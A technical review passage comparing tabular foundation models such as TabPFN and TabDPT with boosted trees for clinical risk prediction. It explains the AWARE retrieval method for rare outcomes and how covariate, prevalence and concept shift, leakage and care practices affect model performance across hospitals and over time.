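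Wu and colleagues used a release from the version 2 series and found TabPFN among the best, while Shaktah and colleagues used the newer version 2.5 and found it slightly behind, so model version does not explain the disagreement between the first two studies. None of these studies tested TabPFN-3.5 or Kumo-Tabular, which limits what they can show about the current leaders. Cannistraci and Vogt (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, give an idea of how much the models have improved. They replaced half the layers of TabFM, another 2026 foundation model, with a simple linear step, and it still outperformed tuned boosted trees across 171 classification datasets, though only eight of those are clinical.

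### From small tables to intensive-care records

*Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* tests more directly where in-context models lose their advantage. It compares 16 methods on 12 small and medium public datasets, on intensive-care records and on an Irish hospital cohort, and it introduces a partial remedy called AWARE. Three of the 16 are in-context models:

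- **TabPFN**, in version 2.
- **kNNPFN**, which gives the TabPFN network only the past patients most similar to the new one.
- **TabDPT**, which also selects similar patients but learned from real tables during pretraining.

On the 12 public datasets, the in-context models ranked high on average without any tuning, but TabPFN had a higher AUROC than all three boosted-tree packages on only four of the nine classification datasets. Two of its clearest losses were on tables with more than 100,000 rows. On one of these, a diabetes dataset with 101,766 rows, its AUROC was 0.635, compared with 0.677 for LightGBM.

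The intensive-care tasks were to predict hospital-acquired infections. MIMIC-IV comes from the same Boston hospital as the emergency data above, and the eICU data come from more than 200 US hospitals. The team used the first 24 hours of each stay in MIMIC-IV and the first 12 hours in eICU, and reduced each table to at most 500 columns. Every method that needed tuning got 30 tuning trials per task. The table shows AUROCs, with the best of XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost in the third column.

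| Task | Event rate | Best boosted trees | TabPFN | TabDPT | TabDPT with AWARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, MIMIC-IV | 10.6% | 0.914 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.925 |
| Urinary infection, MIMIC-IV | 16.1% | 0.659 | 0.639 | 0.658 | 0.674 |
| Ventilator pneumonia, MIMIC-IV | 8.8% | 0.754 | 0.783 | 0.784 | 0.802 |
| Sepsis, eICU | 6.3% | 0.983 | 0.821 | 0.961 | 0.990 |
| Urinary infection, eICU | 1.4% | 0.937 | 0.641 | 0.882 | 0.935 |

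Across the five tasks, boosted trees and a few neural networks with built-in column selection moved up the rankings, while the in-context models without AWARE moved down. Most of the drop was on eICU, where TabPFN scored 0.641 for urinary infection, compared with 0.937 for CatBoost and 0.922 for logistic regression. On MIMIC-IV, the in-context models stayed close to boosted trees and beat them for ventilator pneumonia. Brima and Atemkeng found the same split, with XGBoost ahead on eICU and foundation models ahead on the Boston data.

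The eICU tables have more rows and rarer outcomes than the MIMIC-IV tables, and their patients come from many hospitals, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. Their 120,000 or more rows also far exceed the 10,000 that this version of TabPFN was built for. An AUROC of 0.98 for sepsis is unusually high, and some columns may partly reveal the outcome. The inputs included diagnoses and treatments from the first 12 hours, and the team also used diagnosis codes and treatment indicators to define the outcomes. A decision tree can split on such a column, whereas a simple measure of overall similarity gives it no more weight than any other.

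The intensive-care tables differ from the public ones much more in columns than in rows. They have up to 500 columns, while none of the 12 "small and medium" datasets has more than 49. The MIMIC-IV tables have between 24,145 and 35,885 rows, and four of the 12 datasets have more rows than that.

### Three stress tests

To separate these influences, the AWARE study varied one property of the intensive-care data at a time. It measured performance by AUPRC, which summarises PPV across all levels of sensitivity and equals the event rate for a model that guesses at random.

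The first test increased the number of training patients from 1,000 to 50,000. The in-context models did best with about 1,000 patients. All methods generally improved with more data, but the in-context models levelled off sooner, and beyond about 10,000 patients the best neural networks trained on the task matched or overtook several of them. This supports the idea that sample size was one reason TabPFN did well in Jining.

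In the second test, the team increased the number of columns from 10 to 500, adding the most informative first, so later columns brought little new information and more noise. TabDPT became increasingly sensitive to the extra columns, while the best tree-based or other conventional model and the best task-trained neural network stayed comparatively stable from 200 columns onward. Boosted trees can ignore useless columns because they choose which column to split on at each step.

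For the third test, the team kept the training set at 10,000 patients but raised the ratio of patients without the event to patients with it from 5:1 to 500:1. This cut the number of events in the training set from about 1,667 to 20. The test set kept its original event rate, so the chance level of the AUPRC did not change and any decline came from worse learning. Every type of model got worse. TabDPT and kNNPFN held up fairly well at first, then dropped more steeply from 200:1, or about 50 training events. The best conventional model also declined sharply, particularly beyond 50:1, while the best neural network trained on the task held up better.

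Rare outcomes are therefore a problem for boosted trees as well as for in-context models. The event rate and the number of events fell together in this test, so it cannot show which one hurt performance. The distinction matters because a hospital with a 0.2% event rate and a million past patients would have about 2,000 events to learn from, rather than 20.

### How rare cases drop out of the context

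In-context models that select similar patients have another weakness when outcomes are rare. They cannot use every past patient for each prediction, so they predict only from a limited number of retrieved patients, at most 1,024 in the AWARE study.

Suppose a hospital has 100,000 past patients, of whom 0.5%, or 500, had the event. If the model used 200 of the 100,000 chosen at random, the context would contain one event on average, but 37% of such contexts would include no patient who had the event ($0.995^{200} \approx 0.37$). Using 1,024 random patients would raise the average to about five events.

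Retrieving similar past patients should work better than choosing them at random. If the new patient has a 10% risk, 200 past patients who resemble her in the ways that affect risk would include about 20 with the event. The standard way to find them is to treat each patient's row as a point in space, with one dimension per column, and take the nearest points. This works only if distance reflects medical similarity, but each uninformative column adds a random amount to the distance.

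For example, suppose that ten columns carry all the information about risk, and one past patient matches the new patient exactly on those ten. With only these columns, the matching patient is always nearer than a random past patient. If 490 columns unrelated to the outcome are added, the matching patient is nearer only about 60% of the time, assuming all the columns are independent, with normally distributed values on the same scale. Real columns are correlated, so the exact figure will differ, but the effect is the same. As irrelevant columns accumulate, the retrieved group becomes more like a random sample of past patients, and the expected number of events falls from 20 back toward one.

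The Irish cohort gives some support for this explanation. Its readmission table has almost 29,000 columns, many of them codes that are blank for most patients. TabPFN without retrieval had an AUROC of 0.828 for readmission, while kNNPFN, which uses the same network with the nearest patients as context, scored 0.706. Retrieval did better for urinary infection in eICU, where the team had reduced the table to at most 500 columns: kNNPFN scored 0.876 and TabPFN 0.641. Choosing patients by distance can therefore be much better than not selecting them, provided that enough of the distance comes from useful columns.

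### Learning which patients to retrieve

AWARE replaces the ordinary distance with one learned for each task. A small neural network first gives every column a weight between 0 and 1, which can differ from patient to patient, and multiplies the column's value by it. It then converts the weighted row into a short list of numbers, which serves as the patient's position for retrieval. In training, it tries to place patients with the same outcome close together. For patient $i$, the loss is

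$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\sum_{j \ne i,\; y_j = y_i} e^{-d(z_i, z_j)/T}}{\sum_{k \ne i} e^{-d(z_i, z_k)/T}}$$

Here $z$ is a patient's position, $y$ the outcome, $d$ the distance between two positions and $T$ a constant that sets how quickly a patient's influence fades with distance. The fraction is the share of nearby weight that belongs to patients with the same outcome. The loss is 0.11 when that share is 90% and 2.30 when it is 10%.

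This training would not work well on ordinary batches when the event is rare. At a 0.5% event rate, a batch of 200 patients has one event on average, which leaves that patient with no other event patient to move toward. AWARE therefore draws patients with and without the event about equally often. It also trains five versions of the network on different parts of the data and averages the positions they give each patient, which makes retrieval more stable. For kNNPFN and TabDPT, it also trains a very small adapter that adjusts the rows before they enter the foundation model, whose weights do not change.

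On the intensive-care tasks, AWARE improved TabDPT's average AUROC rank from 8.6 to 1.8. In the stress tests, its relative gain in AUPRC rose from about 0.3% with the smallest training sets to between 3% and 4% with larger ones. The gain also grew as conditions became harder, reaching nearly 7% at 500 columns and just over 12% at 500 negatives per positive.

In the Irish cohort, the task was to predict which patients would acquire CPE, a group of gut bacteria that resist last-resort antibiotics. This was the rarest outcome, affecting only about one patient in 436. With AWARE, kNNPFN's AUPRC rose from 0.141 to 0.232, about 100 times the chance level of 0.0023. XGBoost, the best of the boosted-tree packages, reached only 0.036. AUROC rose only from 0.760 to 0.782, so the improvement was mainly among the patients with the highest scores. These results are uncertain because the whole cohort of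 45,333 patients has only about 104 cases, and even a test set with a third of the patients would contain about 35. The team also took most of the results for other methods from its earlier work on the same cohort.

Even with AWARE, in-context models trail XGBoost on some measures. For urinary infection in eICU, AWARE raised TabDPT's AUPRC from 0.103 to 0.160, but XGBoost reached 0.174. For sepsis in eICU, TabDPT with AWARE had the highest AUROC, 0.990, but a lower AUPRC than XGBoost (0.738 against 0.764). AWARE brought TabDPT roughly level with boosted trees on these two tasks, but it requires training a new retrieval network for each one, which loses part of the convenience of a model that needs no training.

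It is also unclear which part of AWARE contributes most to its performance. When the team added the parts one at a time, balanced sampling produced the largest single gain, which fits the idea that missing events are the main problem. But the published results for the individual parts conflict. For the simplest method, which averages the outcomes of the nearest patients, the study reports the same combination of parts in two analyses, with an AUPRC for urinary infection in eICU of 0.139 in one and 0.083 in the other. The benefit of the complete method is more consistent across tasks than the contribution of any single part.

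### Each cohort was tested on its own patients

The AWARE study uses data from several health systems, but it trained and tested a separate model within each cohort. The Boston models predicted outcomes for other Boston patients, and the Irish models for other Irish patients. The results show how models perform when the data change from small, tidy tables to wide hospital records with rare outcomes, but not how a model trained at one hospital performs at another. The team calls for tests at outside hospitals and in later periods.

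The other comparisons have the same limit. Wu and colleagues describe a test on a public diabetes dataset as external validation, and TabPFN and CatBoost again took the top two places. That dataset has a different outcome and different columns from the Jining data, so they had to fit the models again. The test supports the ranking of the methods on small clinical tables, but none of the models trained on the Jining data were tested on patients elsewhere.

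The eICU data identify patients from more than 200 hospitals, so they would allow a stricter test on hospitals left out of training. The AWARE study kept each patient's records on one side of the train-test split, but did not do the same for each hospital. At a new hospital, AWARE's retrieval network would still use column weights learned from the original hospitals, even if doctors there ordered different tests or recorded diagnoses differently.

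## How a new hospital or a later year changes a model's performance

A model fitted on one hospital's records may be used at another where patients are older, where fewer have the predicted event, or where patients with the same recorded data have a different risk. Each affects performance differently, and a lower AUROC alone does not show which of them caused it.

### Three kinds of shift

Let $x$ be a patient's row and $y$ the outcome, 1 for an event and 0 for none. The joint distribution $p(x, y)$ describes how often each combination of row and outcome occurs in a cohort. It can be factored in two ways:

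$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the mix of patients, $p(y \mid x)$ is the risk for a given row, $p(y)$ is the event rate, and $p(x \mid y)$ is the distribution of rows among patients with or without the event.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of patient features, $p(x)$, while the distribution of outcomes given those features, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts ten-year risk of heart disease from age and diabetes. If the model moves from a general practice to a diabetes clinic, many more patients will have diabetes, but a 60-year-old with diabetes may have the same risk in both places.

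In prevalence shift, also called label shift, $p(y)$ changes and $p(x \mid y)$ does not. A model that detects strokes on brain scans might move from a general hospital to a stroke centre. More of the patients there have had a stroke, but a stroke looks the same on the scan.

In concept shift, $p(y \mid x)$ changes. If a better treatment for pneumonia arrives, the risk of the 71-year-old woman in the first section could fall from 8% to 4% with no change in her row. Prevalence shift also changes $p(y \mid x)$, but in a specific way that a formula can correct, so "concept shift" here means any other change in $p(y \mid x)$.

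| Shift | Stays the same | Effect on AUROC | Effect on predicted risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | $p(y \mid x)$ | Can rise or fall | None, if they were right for every row |
| Prevalence | $p(x \mid y)$ | None | All too high or all too low |
| Concept | Possibly $p(x)$ | Can rise, fall or stay the same | Wrong, by amounts that can differ between patients |

The condition in the first row of the table is strict, because a model can look well calibrated overall without meeting it. Suppose a model gives younger patients a risk of 5% and older patients 10%, when the true figures are 3% and 12%. In a cohort with equal numbers of each, the predicted and actual rates are both 7.5%. At a hospital where 90% of patients are older, the model predicts an average of 9.5%, but the actual rate is 11.1%. The condition also requires that the new hospital have no kinds of patient that were absent from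 the training data.

### Correcting for a different event rate

Bayes' rule shows why prevalence shift is easy to correct:

$$\frac{p(y=1 \mid x)}{p(y=0 \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid y=1)}{p(x \mid y=0)} \times \frac{p(y=1)}{p(y=0)}$$

The left side is the patient's odds of the event. The first fraction on the right stays the same under prevalence shift, and the second is the odds of the event in the whole cohort. If the event rate changes from $\pi_{\text{old}}$ to $\pi_{\text{new}}$, each patient's odds therefore change by the same factor:

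$$\text{odds}_{\text{new}} = \text{odds}_{\text{old}} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})}$$

If a model developed where the event rate was 10% predicts a risk of 30% for a patient, her predicted odds are 0.30/0.70, or 0.429. At a hospital with an event rate of 3%, the cohort odds are 0.031 instead of 0.111, so the correction multiplies her odds by the ratio of the two, 0.278. Her new odds are 0.119, a risk of about 10.7%. Without the correction, the model would overstate her risk almost threefold. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% would have a true risk of 6.5%, so a hospital with an alert threshold of 10% would receive an alert for a patient well below that threshold. The correction does not change the order of the patients, because it multiplies everyone's odds by the same number.

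The same formula converts risks from a model, such as eCARTv5, that was trained on an artificially balanced sample. If developers discard event-free rows at random, $p(x \mid y)$ does not change.

Nobody can guarantee this between two hospitals. The second hospital's event rate might be 3% because it admits more low-risk patients, which is covariate shift. A patient with a 30% risk would still have a 30% risk, and the correction would wrongly reduce it to 10.7%. The two event rates are the same in both cases, so deciding whether to apply the formula requires local outcomes. If about 30 of every 100 local patients with predictions near 30% have the event, the predictions are right, and if only about 11 do, they need correcting.

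### How AUROC can fall when every risk is right

The five kinds of patient in the first section had true risks of 2%, 4%, 8%, 15% and 30%. With 100 patients of each kind, a model that gives everyone the right risk has an AUROC of 0.76. If another hospital sends the 2% patients home and admits the 30% patients directly to intensive care, its wards contain only the middle three kinds. The same model still gives every patient there the right risk, but its AUROC is 0.65 because the pairs of patients that were easiest to rank are gone.

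A formula gives the size of this case-mix effect for a continuous range of patients. Suppose a well-calibrated model's predicted log-odds are normally distributed with standard deviation $d$ among patients who have the event, and with the same $d$ among those who do not. Calibration then requires the two groups' means to be $d^2$ apart, because each extra unit of log-odds has to multiply the ratio of event patients to event-free patients by $e$. The difference between a random patient from each group has a mean of $d^2$ and a standard deviation of $d\sqrt{2}$, so the probability that the patient with the event scores higher is

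$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d^2}{d\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. When $d$ is 1.2 the AUROC is 0.80, and when $d$ is 0.8 it is 0.71. A drop of 0.09 can therefore come entirely from patients who are more alike. A hospital with a wider range of patients would see the AUROC rise for the same reason, without any improvement in the model.

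A hospital can check for this effect by calculating the AUROC the model would have if all its predicted risks were correct, as in the five-patient example. If the observed AUROC is close to that figure, case mix explains the drop. If it is much lower, the model is ranking patients worse than its predicted risks imply.

### Which shift to expect

van Amsterdam argues that the type of shift depends on whether the inputs cause the outcome or result from it. In prognosis, present characteristics such as age and cholesterol help to cause a later heart attack. A different mix of patients then changes $p(x)$, which can alter the AUROC but leaves correct risks correct. In diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms, so a different mix changes $p(y)$, which leaves the AUROC alone and makes the risks wrong.

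To test this theory, van Amsterdam used a published review with 1,170 external validations of 342 cardiovascular models. As the theory predicts, AUROC varied more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones, with about eight times the variance in its relative change (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1). However, only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models. The review also had no figures on calibration, so the other half of the theory remains untested.

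If a prognostic model has the same AUROC and calibration at two hospitals, the likely reason is that their patients are similar, so the result gives little assurance about a third hospital with different patients. Calibration that holds despite a change in AUROC is stronger evidence that the model's predicted risks will be accurate elsewhere.

Models of deterioration on the ward fall partly into both categories. Old age can contribute to sepsis that has not yet begun, whereas fast breathing may be an early effect of sepsis that has already begun. When a model uses both kinds of input, neither measure is sure to be stable.

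An unrecorded patient characteristic can also make $p(y \mid x)$ differ between hospitals, even when the disease acts in the same way at both. Suppose frail patients who are breathing fast have a 30% risk of deterioration and other fast-breathing patients have a 6% risk, but the record does not include frailty. The average risk for fast-breathing patients is then 18% at a hospital where half of them are frail and 8.4% at one where a tenth are. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) show in *When Shift Happens* that a change in a hidden common cause of this kind can alter $p(x)$, $p(y)$, $p(x \mid y)$ and $p(y \mid x)$ all at once. In that case, neither the prevalence formula nor the guarantee for covariate shift applies.

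### Records reflect care as well as disease

A hospital record also depends on what staff choose to measure, which treatments they give and what they write down. Random splits hide a model's dependence on these choices, because the same staff, rules and software produced both the training and test rows.

Test orders are a common example. Suppose doctors at one hospital order a lactate test only for the 10% of patients who worry them. Of those patients, 12% deteriorate, compared with 2% of the rest. Whether a doctor ordered the test is a strong predictor, and it works just as well on held-out patients chosen at random from the same hospital. A second hospital, where 3% of patients also deteriorate, orders lactate for everyone on admission. A model that used only whether the test was ordered would give every patient there a 12% risk, so it could not rank them. Comparing how often each hospital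 orders each test would expose the problem before any outcomes are available.

A missing value may also have nothing to do with the patient. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) combined nine intensive-care databases from three continents in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*. Two of the Chinese databases contain very few values for mean arterial pressure. At a hospital that normally records this measurement, a blank might mean that a patient was stable, but in those two databases the value is usually blank. Software can also change within one hospital. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, the source of the MIMIC data, replaced its intensive-care information system in 2008. If records from before and after that date were split at random, the training data would include rows from both systems, so the model would be tested only on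 systems it had already seen. Training on the years before the change and testing on the years after would show how much the model depended on the old system.

Treatments can be misleading predictors because doctors give them to patients who are already ill. Londschien and colleagues use the example of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. This effect should be the same everywhere. But vasopressors are also associated with death because the sickest patients receive them, and this association changes if a hospital starts to prescribe them earlier or to milder cases.

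Antibiotic orders can also inflate a sepsis model's measured performance. Wong and colleagues list the use of antibiotics as an input among the possible reasons the first Epic model performed poorly. Their definition of sepsis requires a suspected infection, identified by a body fluid culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. An antibiotic order is therefore part of the outcome as well as a sign that a doctor already suspects infection. In a random split, a model can score well by finding patients whom doctors are already treating. A stricter test counts only predictions made before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order. When Wong and colleagues applied this test to the second version of the Epic model, its AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 across the four health systems.

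Some columns contain information that did not exist at the time of the prediction, an error called leakage. Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, describe a dataset for predicting death whose nine inputs include the number of days from enrolment to death or last follow-up. Nobody can know this number when a patient enrols, and a low value may mean that the patient died early. They removed another column because it directly revealed who had died. Hospital tables can have the same fault if they include diagnosis codes that staff assign at discharge.

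Leakage is harder to catch than the other problems because temporal and grouped splits can miss it. A leaking column is just as informative in next year's records, or in another hospital's, as long as those records are also complete. To find it, developers need to check when each value entered the record and rebuild every row as it stood at the time of the prediction. Running the model on live data without showing staff the results has the same effect, because future values don't exist yet.

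Recorded outcomes also depend on care. Londschien and colleagues define circulatory failure as low blood pressure, or treatment to raise it, together with lactate above 2 mmol/L. If two hospitals each have 100 patients who truly meet this definition, but the first measures lactate in 90 of them and the second in 50, their records will contain 90 and 50 events. A model that is well calibrated at the first hospital will seem to overestimate risk by 80% at the second. A random split of one hospital's data won't reveal this discrepancy, because the same measuring habits affect both the training and test rows. Clinicians could find it by applying the same criteria to a sample of records from each hospital, including records of patients without a recorded event.

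Treatment can prevent the event that a model predicts. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 30% risk under usual care. It alerts nurses, whose response prevents half of the expected events, so 15 patients deteriorate instead of 30. The model then appears to overestimate risk by a factor of two, and the 15 patients whose deterioration was prevented count as false alarms. A model retrained on these records would give such patients a risk of 15%, which is correct only while they keep receiving the extra treatment. If the hospital stopped sending alerts for them because 15% seemed low, their risk would return to 30%.

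If the new records were split at random, the 15% predictions would look well calibrated, because both parts contain treated patients. Outcomes for similar patients on wards without alerts would show the risk under usual care. Comparing outcomes before and after an alert goes live is less informative if an older alert was already running. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed at their historical level after the second Epic model went live, but the first version had already been sending alerts at the same sites.

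### In-context models assume a single distribution

Tabular foundation models have no fixed knowledge of any hospital, which might suggest that they are less tied to one. But their pretraining includes an assumption about where the new patient comes from. *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* (2026) writes the quantity that pretraining minimises as

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\;\mathbb{E}_{D \sim P^m}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P}\left[\,\text{loss}\big(\Phi(D, x),\, y\big)\right]$$

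$P$ is the distribution behind one artificial table, $D$ is a context of $m$ labelled rows, $(x, y)$ is the row to predict, and $\Phi$ is the network. The context and the row to predict both come from $P$, so pretraining teaches the network to predict the outcome of another row from the same source as its context.

If the context comes from a hospital with a 10% event rate and the network is used at a hospital with a 3% rate, it will return about 30% for a patient whose correct risk is 10.7%. The context has no outcomes from the second hospital to show that the rate is lower there. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) describes such failures as silent, because the network returns a probability as usual. A practical advantage of in-context models is that a hospital can replace the context with its own patients without retraining, though it may have too few local events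 if the outcome is rare.

Tests outside hospitals confirm that these models can lose performance when the data change. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* compared nine of them on credit, voting and childhood lead data. For each dataset, it tested the models on people from the training population and on people from a different one. The AUROC typically fell by 0.003 to 0.060 on the different population, although a few models did slightly better there. The largest falls were for lead poisoning, where the two populations differed in household poverty. The credit results are imprecise because the test set from the training population has only 278 rows. Even if half of those rows had the outcome, an AUROC near 0.72 would have a margin of error of about ±0.06, as large as the biggest fall in the study.

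Nguyen and colleagues found that a shift lowered accuracy by 15.6 percentage points on a heart disease dataset but raised it by 2.3 points on one about hospital readmission of patients with diabetes. The type of shift also matters. In *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) conclude that TabPFN is suitable for small datasets with covariate shift and balanced classes but is weak under concept shift. They still recommend tree-based models for general use in changing conditions. Hospital outcomes are rarely balanced, so most clinical tasks don't meet their conditions for using TabPFN.

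### Drift-Resilient TabPFN

Helli and colleagues tried to relax TabPFN's assumption of a single distribution so that it could handle data that change over time. In the artificial tables used to train ordinary TabPFN, the causal diagram stays the same for every row. In their version, each row also belongs to a time period, and the strength of a few causal links changes between periods. A second random diagram takes the period as input and determines these changes, so several links can change together. Depending on which links change, a table can have covariate, prevalence or concept shift, or a combination. The network is trained to predict outcomes in later periods from labelled rows in earlier ones. After training on about 31 million such tables, it can look for a trend in the labelled rows and extend it.

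On eight artificial datasets, the new version had an AUROC of 0.844 for later periods, compared with 0.749 for the best other method. On ten real datasets, its AUROC for later periods was 0.822, compared with 0.820 for ordinary TabPFN, a difference well within the margin of error. Calibration improved more clearly, with the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies falling from 0.083 to 0.062 on the real data. On rows from the same periods as the training data, the new version was slightly worse than ordinary TabPFN, with an AUROC of 0.887 compared with 0.894.

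On the real datasets in the same experiment, an in-context model and a tree model declined by similar amounts over time. Ordinary TabPFN and CatBoost each lost 0.06 to 0.07 in AUROC between the training periods and later ones, so TabPFN kept its initial lead.

These results provide almost no evidence about hospitals. Only two of the ten real datasets are medical. One is the mortality dataset whose inputs include days to death or last follow-up. The other covers 303 patients with suspected heart disease, and its "time periods" are four-year bands of patient age. Testing on later periods therefore meant testing on older patients rather than patients treated in later years.

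The method also needs a trend to extend. A gradual rise in test ordering over several years might continue into the next, but the method cannot use earlier records to predict the effect of new software that a hospital installs on a single day. Hospitals have no natural order as years do, so there is no trend to extend to a new one. Helli and colleagues leave shifts between places to future work.

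Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on their own 14 datasets, where its average accuracy after a shift was 1.4 percentage points lower than the ordinary model's. The gap was 2.2 points where shifts did the most harm. Seven of the 14 datasets were image or text collections converted into tables, and many of the shifts were unrelated to time, so the test was well outside the method's intended use. Still, the result shows that a model pretrained for one kind of change can do worse than an ordinary model under another.

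### Do causal predictors transfer better?

Another approach uses only inputs that cause the outcome, on the grounds that causes act the same way everywhere while other associations depend on local practice. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) describes two versions for clinical models. One keeps only the direct causes of the outcome. The other uses a causal diagram to find the smallest set of inputs that makes all the others redundant, a set that can include both causes and consequences of the outcome.

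The theory behind the first version holds if the data include every direct cause of the outcome and those causes produce the outcome in the same way at the new hospital. A model based on those causes then has the smallest possible worst-case error, however much the causes themselves differ between hospitals.

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested whether models that use only causes of the outcome hold up better on a new population. They used 16 tasks, four of them about hospital patients. For each task, they selected a strict set of inputs that almost certainly cause the outcome and a broader set that arguably do. Models with all the inputs had the highest accuracy in all 16 tasks, on both the original population and the new one. The causal models also did not lose less accuracy when the population changed. In five tasks, the data included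 likely consequences of the outcome, and adding these to the causal inputs improved accuracy on the new population in all five.

The test of the strict sets was uneven. For two intensive-care tasks, the strict set had only five of the 7,491 columns, and in seven of the 16 tasks the strict models did little more than predict the most common outcome for everyone. For hospital deaths, that was enough to give the causal model a smaller loss than the full one. A model that predicts survival for everyone is 90% accurate at any hospital where 10% of patients die, but it can't identify which patients are at risk. Nastl and Hardt's findings still held with balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to patients with and without the event.

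The broader sets, which kept 1,445 of the 7,491 columns, are a fairer test. In 15 of the 16 tasks, the models using them had a loss of accuracy indistinguishable from that of the full models, so removing most of the columns for causal reasons did not make the models more stable. But both intensive-care tasks use MIMIC-III data, which come from a single hospital, so they do not test how the models perform at another one.

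Hidden causes may explain these results. In the frailty example, suppose the record notes whether a patient uses a walking aid. The aid does not cause deterioration, so selecting only causal inputs would exclude it. But it helps separate the fast-breathing patients with a 30% risk from those with a 6% risk, and these risks are the same at both hospitals. Reddy and colleagues show more generally that inputs related to a hidden cause can improve predictions in a new place even when they have no effect on the outcome.

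Londschien and colleagues provide evidence on the other side. Their method, anchor regression, keeps all the inputs but discourages the model from using them in ways that fit some hospitals better than others. It minimises

$$\sum_i r_i^2 + (\gamma - 1)\sum_e n_e\,\bar{r}_e^{\,2}$$

where $r_i$ is the error for observation $i$, $\bar{r}_e$ is the average error in database $e$, and $n_e$ is the number of observations there. When $\gamma$ is 1, this is ordinary regression. A larger $\gamma$ penalises a model whose predictions are too high on average in one database and too low in another, even if the errors cancel out overall. The team also built a version for gradient-boosted trees, although the theoretical guarantees for the linear version do not extend to it.

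They used both versions to predict circulatory failure, kidney injury and two laboratory values in data from 400,000 patients. They held out the three databases that differed most from the rest for testing: one from a children's hospital, one of patients with suspected infection, and one from a group of Chicago hospitals with sparser records. This test is more relevant than Nastl and Hardt's because the new patients came from other hospitals. Anchor regression improved performance in new databases, but mainly in the most dissimilar ones, so the benefit may be small for a hospital that resembles those in the training data.

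The best way to train a model also depends on how much local data is available. Londschien and colleagues found that with very few local patients, a model trained only on the other databases did best. With more local patients, refitting that model to them worked better, and beyond a certain number, data from the other databases added nothing.

One of the two studies removed columns, while the other limited how the model could use them. Neither supports deleting an input just because it does not cause the outcome. A lactate order, for instance, may be a useful sign of severity but also reflect a hospital's ordering habits. Developers can find out which effect is stronger only by testing the model with and without it at hospitals that were not in the training data.

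## Measured losses between hospitals and over time

Some of the clearest measurements of how much performance a model loses at another hospital come from intensive care, because researchers can obtain several large databases of these patients. Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, used four databases with 311,400 stays after exclusions: one from a hospital in Amsterdam, one from a Swiss hospital, MIMIC-IV from Boston, and eICU from 208 American hospitals. They trained neural networks on 52 inputs, mostly vital signs and laboratory values, and left out other illnesses, drugs and procedures. The models for death made one prediction per stay, after the first 24 hours. The models for kidney injury and sepsis predicted every hour whether the condition would begin in the next six hours.

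### Moving between four intensive-care databases

The models had AUROCs of 0.842 to 0.861 for death, 0.826 to 0.885 for kidney injury and 0.741 to 0.816 for sepsis on held-out stays from the databases they were trained on. Performance generally fell in the other databases. The largest drop was 0.210, from 0.885 to about 0.68, for a kidney-injury model trained on data from Amsterdam and tested on eICU.

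The Amsterdam and eICU patients differed in many ways. Surgical admissions made up 72% of the total in Amsterdam and 19% in eICU, and kidney injury affected 19% of stays in Amsterdam and 38% in eICU. The recorded outcome also depends on how staff measure creatinine and urine output. The study doesn't show which of these differences caused the loss in performance. Models trained on either American database transferred better, especially to the other American database.

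A model can also maintain its AUROC at a new hospital and still perform worse than a model trained there. The sepsis model trained on eICU scored 0.02 higher in Boston than on eICU patients, but a model trained on Boston patients scored more than 0.05 higher than that. Rockenschaub and colleagues therefore recommend training a second model on the new hospital's data, if there is enough, to find out what performance is achievable there.

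Models trained on three databases together and tested on the fourth often did about as well as the best model from any single outside database, so a hospital would not have to guess which database resembled it most. For each outcome, the table compares these pooled models with locally trained ones on the databases where local training gave the highest and lowest AUROC.

| Outcome and test database | Trained locally | Trained on the other three | Difference |
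|---|---|---|---|
| Death, Boston | 0.861 | 0.833 | −0.028 |
| Death, Switzerland | 0.842 | 0.791 | −0.051 |
| Kidney injury, Amsterdam | 0.885 | 0.856 | −0.029 |
| Kidney injury, Switzerland | 0.826 | 0.683 | −0.143 |
| Sepsis, Boston | 0.816 | 0.787 | −0.029 |
| Sepsis, eICU | 0.741 | 0.711 | −0.030 |

In five of the six cases, a hospital that relied on outside data lost 0.03 to 0.05. The exception was kidney injury in Switzerland, where pooling did not prevent a large loss. Pooled models also often overestimated risk.

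Five training methods designed to improve transfer did not solve the problem. One of them, VREx, penalises a model for fitting some databases better than others. It raised the AUROC for kidney injury from 0.683 to 0.754 in the Swiss data, but lowered it from 0.804 to 0.656 in eICU and from 0.835 to 0.746 in Boston. A hospital would need its own outcome data to know whether such a method helps there.

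### Results at 46 American hospitals

Losses can be small when the training data already include many hospitals. In *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018) used 50,106 stays from the 46 eICU hospitals that had at least 500 stays each. They trained a logistic regression on half of the hospitals to predict in-hospital death and tested it on the other half. Its AUROC was 0.854 in cross-validation, and the AUROCs at the new hospitals varied around that figure, with a slightly lower average.

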